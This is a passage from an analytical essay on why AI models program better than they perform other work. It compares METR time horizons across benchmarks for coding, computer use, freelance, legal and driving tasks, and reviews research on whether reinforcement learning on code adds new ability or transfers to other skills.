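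Companies may state their ambitions partly for investors, so what they buy is better evidence of their aims. At Google DeepMind, research teams choose many of the training environments themselves. According to Kourabi and Patel, these teams have concentrated on coding and computer use, especially machine-learning tasks. A company that cared only about selling coding tools would have less reason to favour machine learning.

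Better tools could save AI developers a lot of money on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, compared with $2.38 billion for serving customers. If better tools made that $5.93 billion of computing 10% more productive, the gain would be worth almost $600 million in half a year.

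Anthropic already uses its models heavily for its own programming. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the prospectus figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Both numbers are self-reported, and neither measures research progress. The accepted code all counts as Claude's, even if an engineer decided what to build, rejected several attempts and reviewed the result. Models can also write long code where a person would have written a few lines, so 45 times as much code could mean a much smaller increase in useful work.

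We also can't infer from the 90% figure why Anthropic trained Claude to program. The figure would be the same if Anthropic had trained the model for customers and its engineers had then started using it.

### Staff and usage data

An AI company employs many people who can read code, so its own researchers can often spot an unfair test in a coding task. For tasks in medicine, law or finance, the company has to bring in outside professionals, usually through firms such as Mercor. These contractors design the tasks, write the expected solutions and sometimes grade the model's attempts.

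This makes other subjects more expensive to train on, but money can solve the problem, as Mercor's revenue shows. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard. It's harder to manage them and control quality, for example by making sure they don't hand the work to a language model. Familiarity with programming probably helps most here, because someone at the AI company can check a contractor's coding task but may need a second doctor to check a medical one.

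Usage data is a weaker explanation, at least for the largest developers. It matters to Cursor and Windsurf, which sell coding tools. Kourabi and Patel report that both companies used data from their users to help train competitive models, despite having far fewer resources than the large developers. But usage data isn't unique to coding. Google can observe how hundreds of millions of people use its document and spreadsheet software. As of January 2026 it had not yet trained Gemini on that behaviour, which Kourabi and Patel attribute partly to internal politics.

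Large developers also seem to want more code than their own products provide. ChinaTalk reports that data vendors spend heavily to buy companies' private repositories, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed startups for their code. Usage data also can't explain how the focus on software began, since a company needs a popular coding product before it can collect any.

### Which came first, the revenue or the training?

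The order of events suggests that code became lucrative because developers could train on it, rather than that they trained on it because it was already lucrative. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, Anthropic was still a small business, with total revenue of $386 million that year. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on training for coding with attracting its business customers.

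But companies often invest before revenue arrives, and in 2024 it was clear that businesses paid programmers well. The timing only rules out that developers were responding to large existing coding sales.

Computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications through their ordinary interfaces, is a better test because developers want the skill but training it is harder. OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites to train for it, and Anthropic has given it high priority for some time. Success is also often easy to check, such as whether an order went through. Yet the podcaster Dwarkesh observes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that progress has been much slower than in coding.

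Dwarkesh's explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many identical attempts in parallel. Containers allow this for code, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can use replicas instead, but building them takes a lot of manual work. Dwarkesh also mentions that models see less good visual data in pretraining and that video fills up their context faster, so grindability isn't the only difference from coding. Still, the comparison suggests that demand alone was not enough to produce the kind of progress seen in coding.

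Mathematics was as easy to train on as code from the start, but it has a much smaller market, and developers may now be losing interest in it. The small market could explain this, but so could poor transfer from mathematics to other skills. Either way, developers seem to want more from a subject than answers that are easy to check.

In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at the data company Scale AI said that some developers were concentrating on coding while others pursued business or consumer uses. Tests are equally cheap for all of them, so their commercial plans probably account for much of the difference in focus.

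Most plausibly, developers first made rapid progress in software because it was easier to train for, and revenue then gave them a reason to keep going. Revenue from one year's progress pays for more training the next, so the two causes become harder to separate over time.

A slowdown in sales would help show whether a developer trains on code mainly for revenue or mainly to automate its own research. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but grew only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is close to saturation. If it is, a developer that mainly wants revenue should start moving its effort to other work, while one that mainly wants to automate its research has little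 reason to.

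## How far is software skill ahead of other skills?

In mid-2025, AI models were roughly two years further ahead in software than in operating a computer through its screen, but their software skill was about level with their skill at mathematics and science questions. Models have since become much better at computer use and at paid professional work, but a rough calculation suggests that in mid-2026 software still had most of its lead over computer use.

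The time horizon is a better unit for measuring software's lead than benchmark percentages, because it expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human needs. Percentages can't measure the lead because each benchmark's makers decide how hard its tasks are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) makes the widest comparison of time horizons, using nine existing benchmarks.

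### How METR compared the domains

METR mostly relied on scores that others had already published, together with estimates of how long people take on each task. It assumed that a model's probability of success *P* falls with the length of the task along an S-shaped curve:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The slope β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If *c* is zero and *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half.

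Some benchmarks have separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, which allowed METR to estimate both *h* and β. Others have only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both, so METR set β to 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the *h* that would produce the published score. At that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, so a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

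The human times are often rough estimates. For LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style programming problems, METR's Thomas Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, the times he had needed when preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, a set of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs, METR used the length of the demonstrations, increased to allow for the 28% of tasks that people fail.

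Software, contest mathematics and science questions all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were around two minutes, 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate.

Software had no clear lead over mathematics or science questions. The benchmarks for all three use self-contained problems that can be checked against an answer or a test. The large gap was between these problems and tasks that involve clicking through applications and websites.

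Some skills don't fit on this scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Questions about long videos are not much harder than questions about short ones, so extrapolating this slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, even though the model can't do 17 hours of work. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, so price can't replace time as a measure of difficulty.

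How far software skill leads depends on the skill it is compared with, and in other areas AI is far ahead of its software skill. METR cites a suggestion that chess engines have time horizons of years. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### Converting the gap into years

We can convert a ratio between two horizons into a time lag if we know how fast horizons double. A factor of 50 is log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of 22.6 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

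The answer depends more on the doubling time than on the exact ratio. From 2024, software horizons doubled every four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

| Software horizon is longer by a factor of | Doublings | Lag at 4 months per doubling | Lag at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
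| 50 | 5.6 | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 3.6 years |

The slower rate is relevant to estimating how long ago software skill was at the current level of computer use, because part of software's growth since then happened before 2024. Predicting when computer use will reach today's software level depends on how fast computer use will improve, which nobody knows.

The gap in hours can also widen while the lag stays constant. Suppose software has a horizon of 100 minutes and computer use has one of 2 minutes, and both double every four months. A year later, the horizons are 800 and 16 minutes. The ratio is still 50 and the lag is still under two years, but the difference has grown from about an hour and a half to about 13 hours.

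### Computer use since 2025

Epoch AI reported that the best systems in 2025 solved a little over 40% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, while people solved about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a revised version of the benchmark, listed 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best agent system. Models can now do most desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes.

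To test longer work, the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, filling in an old-fashioned web portal, and matching receipts in an email account with charges at a bank. Some employee details appear only in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

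Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint reached, while the strict score counts a task only if the agent reaches all of them. The best configuration in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%.

At about $72 per attempt, each completed task costs $350. A person paid $100 an hour would do a 1.6-hour task for $160.

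The agents' mistakes have changed since the first OSWorld. More than 75% of a sample of failures on that benchmark involved inaccurate mouse clicks. On the longer tasks, agents usually carry out individual actions well, but they forget constraints, miss information that arrives while they are working, guess when they should ask, and don't verify the result. They spend less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

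#### A rough horizon for mid-2026

METR has not published a horizon for OSWorld 2.0, but its method for benchmarks with a single score gives an approximate one. If we assume every task takes the median 96 minutes and set β to 0.6, a strict score of 20.6% corresponds to a horizon of about 20 minutes. At the rate METR had measured, a doubling every four months, the computer-use horizon would have grown from two minutes in March 2025 to 27 minutes by June 2026, so actual growth was close to that rate.

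By then software horizons had reached about 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure. That is 48 times 20 minutes, about the same ratio as a year earlier.

This estimate is fragile, and the two horizons come from different models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks shorter than 45 minutes, which suggests the true computer-use horizon was below 20 minutes. The true software horizon may also have been above 16 hours. Both would make the real gap larger than estimated. But a strict pass on 27 checkpoints may be a harsher standard than METR applies to software, which would make the gap smaller.

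#### Scores that don't compare

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly after June, but companies ran different versions of it. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report on a model's tests that accompanies its release) together give four results for the same model, Claude Opus 5:

| Who ran the test | Conditions | Partial score | Strict score |
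|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | Maximum effort, several actions per step | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| The benchmark's authors, as listed by OpenAI | Only tasks that work without internet access | 70.2% | – |
| Anthropic, for the release of Opus 5 | Average of five runs | 70.6% | – |
| Anthropic, for the release of Fable 5.1 | Modified tasks and grading | 75.4% | 39.6% |

We can therefore conclude little from a seven-point difference in the partial score when two companies ran their own tests. Anthropic reports a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% for Fable 5.1 under its modified conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on the offline tasks, but no strict score. The highest strict score that Steel.dev lists without such modifications is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

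Strict scores of 32% and 42% correspond to horizons of 40 and 65 minutes by the same rough method as before. We can't calculate a new ratio from these because METR's tasks no longer give a reliable horizon for software.

Computer-use scores also partly measure programming. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 on code, file operations and interfaces meant for programs, so it often didn't use the screen. Similarly, on visual tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 answered 42.6% of questions about specialised charts by looking at them, and 86.2% when it could also run code and crop the image. A model that programs well can use code to make up for weaker skills, which raises its scores for those skills and makes software's lead look smaller.

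### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI to find out whether progress on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks translates into economic value. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each.

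People judge the results without a test suite by comparing the agent's work with that of a paid professional, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a paying client would accept it.

The highest share of freelance jobs completed by an AI agent rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). That is a rise from 6 projects to about 39. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 set the July record, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

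The length of the projects accounts for part of the gap between the 16.1% rate and coding scores of 70% or more. If a model had a 16-hour horizon in freelance work, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 would predict a 40% success rate on a 25-hour project. The remaining gap, from 40% to 16.1%, reflects weaker skills, the stricter human standard, or both. The prediction also uses a single length for all projects, although their lengths vary.

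Freelance skill is growing fast by the same measure. The odds of success rose about 7.5-fold between October and July, which corresponds to 3.4 doublings of the horizon, or one every 2.7 months. Only six projects succeeded at the start, so a few more or fewer would change this rate considerably. But there is no sign that freelance work is falling further behind software. The projects include web applications and data analysis, so better programming probably contributed to the rise.

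How skilled a model appears at legal work depends heavily on the scoring rule. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey AI, gives a model a folder of emails, templates and other files and a short request like one a partner would send to an associate. A language model grades the resulting document against expert-written criteria, with a median of 56 per task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria, but met every criterion for a task on only 19.1% of the tasks.

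If the model had an independent 90.8% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 56 only 0.5% of the time. Even on the tasks with the fewest criteria, 23, it would succeed just 11% of the time. Its actual success rate, 19.1%, is higher because it does some documents perfectly and others much worse.

A SWE-bench task is also graded all-or-nothing, but most of its tests already pass before the model changes anything, while a lawyer's document has to be written from scratch. Comparing the 19.1% with a coding score would therefore exaggerate the gap.

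OpenAI's GDPval covers more kinds of professional work, with documents, slides and spreadsheets from 44 occupations. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses 220 of GDPval's tasks in its own test, GDPval-AA v2. Anthropic reports Elo ratings on this test of 1853 for Fable 5.1 and 1723 for Fable 5, calculated from blind comparisons between pairs of outputs. The 130-point difference means Fable 5.1's work should beat Fable 5's about 68% of the time. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't measure how close any model is to a professional.

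Improvements between two versions of a model are easier to compare, since the tasks stay the same. OpenAI lists these results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor:

| Benchmark | Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
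| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks (partial score) | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |

The gain on AutomationBench is as large as the biggest gain in coding, and the mathematics score is close to the maximum. OpenAI ran these tests itself and reports the best score across effort levels. Still, if its training had improved mainly software skill, we would expect the two coding benchmarks to stand out, and they don't.

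### Driving and robots

Self-driving was the slowest domain in METR's comparison, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the driver taking over from the system) as success on a one-hour task. It multiplied the average time between disengagements by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to get the length of drive that a system has a 50% chance of completing, assuming it fails at a constant rate.

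Horizons that double every 20 months grow 1.5-fold a year, while software horizons, doubling every four months, grow eightfold. The ratio between them would grow more than fivefold each year, so there is no fixed lag.

But the data cover only Tesla's system and come from owners' reports and tracking apps. Owners may switch the system on mainly in conditions it can handle. METR believes Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, although Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check. The 20-month figure may therefore be a poor guide to self-driving in general.

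Driving also requires much higher reliability than most programming. A programmer can run an agent again after a failed attempt, so a 50% success rate is often useful, but a car that needed rescuing on every second trip would not be. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to practical use.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots in general still struggle in unstructured environments, with the notable exception of self-driving cars, which have reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. This suggests that other physical work is further behind than driving, but it gives no horizon from which to calculate a lag.

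### Does the lead hold in usable work?

A coding benchmark counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests. A maintainer deciding whether to merge it also cares whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses algorithmic scoring. Its published software horizons use algorithmic scoring, so they overstate the length of the tasks a model can finish to a standard people would accept.

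OpenAI's own coding tests reflect the difference. On the FrontierCode benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code, and avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup. The aim was to produce "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks.

Differences in grading standards matter most when comparing software with freelance work. The Remote Labor Index requires work that matches a professional's, while METR's software horizons only require work that passes automatic checks. Part of software's apparent lead over freelance projects therefore comes from an easier standard. The comparison with computer use is less affected, because OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 also rely mainly on automatic checks.

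However, partly finished work may be more useful in software than elsewhere. When a coding agent fails, the tests often show what is broken, and the programmer can have the agent try again. If a legal document meets 91% of its criteria, a lawyer has to read all of it to find the missing 9%. So even if a model were equally skilled at both, it could save more time in programming.

Writing code is also only part of producing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. A plausible explanation is that reviewing code, testing it with users and deciding what to build have not sped up as much as writing it. Because 180% is the top of a range, we can't calculate from these two figures what share of the extra code went unused.

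The effect on output is therefore a poor measure of how far software skill leads, because a model could be years ahead at programming and still raise the number of finished products only modestly. Similar limits would apply in law or architecture if models became equally good at drafting documents and plans.

### Which skills have no benchmark?

All these comparisons depend on which tasks people have turned into benchmarks. METR warns that almost every benchmark consists of tasks that cost little to run and grade, which also makes them easy to train on with reinforcement learning. It expects real tasks in any field to be harder than the benchmark tasks that represent them, but doesn't know by how much. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make AI's overall progress look faster than it is.

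This selection affects even *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark designed to be realistic. It uses functional checks of the final result wherever possible, and a language model's judgement contributes only 11.5% of the total score. Tasks with too many acceptable outcomes to check reliably were given more specific instructions or dropped. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but the remaining tasks are easier to verify than ordinary office work.

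If models are better at work that is easy to check, benchmarks will understate how far their software skill is ahead of their skill at other work. Benchmarks compare software with the most checkable parts of other fields and leave out negotiations, long-term projects with colleagues, and decisions whose results take years to appear. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this bias because people judge the results, but it is still limited to self-contained projects that a freelancer can complete remotely.

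METR's comparison included few domains with short time horizons. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. The two-year lag for computer use therefore doesn't show how far behind models are in running a department or caring for a patient.

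## Is reinforcement learning the cause of the lead?

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks makes models better at programming. To explain why they program so much better than they do most other work, the training must raise software skill a lot and other skills less. If practice at fixing reported bugs improved a model equally at everything, it would explain the model's progress but not the gap between its skills.

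Experiments on open models show that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can raise software skill a lot. More limited evidence suggests that this training improves other skills only a little, and that training in other subjects improves coding. Software might therefore have led even if developers had spread their training more evenly across subjects.

### Other possible causes

Pretraining data includes a very large amount of code. Public repositories also record how programmers arrive at their code, while nurses and managers leave no similar public record of their work. To prepare the data for SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues copied 4.6 million repositories and assembled 24 million merged pull requests.

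Software work is also entirely digital. A model that writes text can do nearly everything a programmer does to a program, but it can't examine a patient or inspect a building.

Commercial demand contributes to the lead indirectly, mostly by giving developers a reason to train on code. But a company can also improve its coding products without reinforcement learning, by spending money on choosing better pretraining text or on the tools around the model.

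Part of the lead could also come from how researchers measure it. Benchmarks in general are biased towards checkable tasks, and coding benchmarks often have the same format as the training tasks, so a model can score higher by learning the format.

Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning rules out pretraining as the cause of any difference, since both versions have the same pretraining. If the test also differs in format from the training tasks, the comparison shows whether the model learned more than the format.

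### Scores before and after training

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the simplest case, because its reinforcement learning began directly from a pretrained model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. With majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers, the score reached 86.7%.

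A raw pretrained model starts low partly because nobody has yet trained it to answer questions in a useful form. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the finished chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% on the same competition, and R1, trained with both reinforcement learning and worked examples, scored 79.8%. The gain for a model that can already hold a conversation is therefore probably smaller than R1-Zero's 55 points, though still large.

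Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) made a similar comparison for a programming agent in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already specialised for programming. They trained it on 1,700 tasks written by experts, 1,000 in real repositories and 700 in a command-line terminal, using about 14,000 rollouts in total.

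The reward was the share of the requested checks that passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. A rollout that passed 3 of 12 checks without breaking an existing test scored 0.25, and this partial credit lets the model learn from tasks it never completes.

Scores rose on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. The last column shows each gain in doublings of the time horizon, calculated by dividing the change in the log odds of success by 0.6, the average slope of METR's curve.

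| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Horizon doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.3 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 3.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0% | 7.6% | – |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 3.1 |

The bottom three rows are unreliable because the untrained model solved at most one task in each. In the top three, the gain ranges from a third of a doubling to 1.3 doublings, or one to five months of progress at the recent rate. Software's lead over computer use was about 5.6 doublings, so a single small run could account for a noticeable part of it. Large developers train on many more tasks, but their gain can't be estimated by scaling this one up in proportion, because a model probably learns less from each additional task.

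The researchers work for Surge AI, the data company that built the tasks, so they have an interest in a good result. They ran each benchmark only once, and the gains on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon are not statistically significant on their own. But the model probably learned more than a format, because four of the benchmarks appeared after Surge AI collected the training tasks, and two of the six tests used tools and prompts that were not part of the model's training.

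Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote two functions correctly but put them in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the instructions asked. In another task, which had no reference answers, the trained model chose a solution and worked backwards from it to create its own test. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned through training to complete the tasks. They drew these examples mainly from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples can't show whether it also picked up bad habits.

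Some of the gain in other experiments comes from formatting. SWE-RL raised the share of bugs that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could repair, when given the files that needed changing, from 5.4% to 34.8%. But training also raised the share of its edits that were in the required format from 12.2% to 95.6%. Among correctly formatted edits, 44% were right before training and 36% after, perhaps because the bugs on which the untrained model got the format right were easier. A version that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on worked examples is a fairer baseline, because it almost always got the format right. It repaired 29.6% of the bugs, about 5 points less than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

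The training can also fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that an attempt with about 280 SWE-bench tasks and a pass-or-fail reward "defeated us". A model learns little from such a reward if it rarely fixes a bug completely.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

A model's average score can rise because it solves new problems or because it solves the same ones more often. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds.

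Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. Before training, a model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves each of five problems in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other five.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves three times as many as the untrained one. With 64 attempts, the untrained model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model still solves only half. Training made the model more reliable on five problems but left it unable to solve the other five.

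To estimate pass@k for a real problem, researchers sample *n* attempts, count the *c* that succeed, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the sample all failed. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@8 is 24%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover in real models. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem scored about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after it. They also found the pattern in code, including in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming-contest problems. In one of their own runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within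 256 attempts fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't give it new ones.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through wrong reasoning, and is more likely to do so when given hundreds of attempts. They had a language model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had none on Minerva.

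They also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with correct reasoning. The average advantages under GRPO are then

$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

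where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and *p* is 0.3, correct reasoning gets +1.00 and flawed reasoning −0.43. The update favours correct reasoning whenever α is greater than β. This shows which way the training pushes on the problems it uses, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it never solved before.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the model's correct answers might be lucky guesses. They read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The objection is also weaker for code, because it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

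Weak tests can still make an untrained model look more capable than it is. If 1% of its attempts at a problem are wrong but pass, pass@256 for that problem is 92%. The crossover also does not appear in every study of code. Wen and colleagues report that *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting gap on recent problems from LiveCodeBench.

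Both sides tested problems that a model answers in one go. An agent can use what it learns from one action to choose the next, so reinforcement learning might add more for agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They counted a question as solvable if the model succeeded at least once in 64 attempts. Among 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, training made five newly solvable and one no longer solvable. The counts were the same for 100 questions with two independent searches.

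Twelve problems would split ten to two or more unevenly by chance about 4% of the time, so this is modest evidence that training added ability. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result, in which the trained agent stays ahead as the number of attempts grows.

This dispute matters less for the size of software's lead than it may seem. Most benchmarks score a model on single attempts, so greater reliability raises the score even if the model learns nothing new. Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task has 20 necessary steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 98% raises the share of tasks finished from 12% to 67%.

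If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do, it works best on tasks the pretrained model already solves occasionally. The large volume of public code would then be part of the reason training on coding tasks works so well, and so part of the cause of the lead.

### Does coding practice improve other skills?

Researchers seldom test whether coding practice improves other skills. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that in most open work, researchers train on a single domain, typically code or mathematics, and report gains in that same domain.

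SWE-RL is an exception. Wei and colleagues trained a model only on repairing bugs and then tested it on other tasks. They rewarded the model for how closely it matched the accepted fix, not for passing tests, so the results may not carry over exactly to training with tests.

| Skill | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2% | 79.9% | 73.2% |
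| Using code libraries | 29.1% | 29.1% | 24.3% |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Mathematics | 70.9% | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| General knowledge | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.3% |

The largest gain is in predicting a program's output, which is close to the training task, and fine-tuning on examples produces almost the same gain. The mathematics score rises by 2.8 points, and the general knowledge score barely changes. Under stricter grading, the mathematics gain is 10.5 points, but most of that comes from writing the answer in the required form. The paper's abstract also lists library use among the improvements, although the library use scores didn't change.

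These results fit the claim that coding practice raises software skill more than other skills. But practice in other subjects also raises software skill. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised code scores by 6.8 and 5.8 points.

Training on office work can also improve software skill. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. After training, the model ran formal tests in nearly twice as many attempts, and its fixes added substantially fewer lines. The researchers suggest that long tasks of any kind teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work.

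By the same conversion as before, this gain is about half a doubling of the time horizon, compared with a third of a doubling on SWE-Bench Pro after training on Surge AI's 1,700 coding tasks. Office tasks aren't necessarily better practice for coding, because the two experiments used different models and the Qwen model had more room to improve. Surge AI also built the office tasks. Still, a developer could have made its model noticeably better at software without training on any code in this stage.

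*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained with reinforcement learning in other domains. The experiments used models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Guru, a collection of training problems from six domains that the paper introduces. The paper links the improvement to how often these three subjects appear in pretraining data. If this is right, almost any reinforcement learning will help software more than it helps a subject that is rare in that data.

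Guru also reports that selecting problems by difficulty improved results within a domain but reduced the benefit to other domains. Developers of coding agents choose tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which may widen the gap by speeding up progress in software while reducing the benefit to other domains.

Even within software, training on one kind of task doesn't always help with another. According to *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on short standalone programs did not transfer effectively to fixing issues in repositories. Training on writing documentation inside repositories, a simpler task, worked better. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on about 10,300 recorded attempts from software repositories raised its average score on terminal tasks from 47.0% to 50.0%. The gain is small for such closely related work, and it came from imitation, not reinforcement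 learning.

Agents trained on other work also show limits. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent on search, and it could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after the training.

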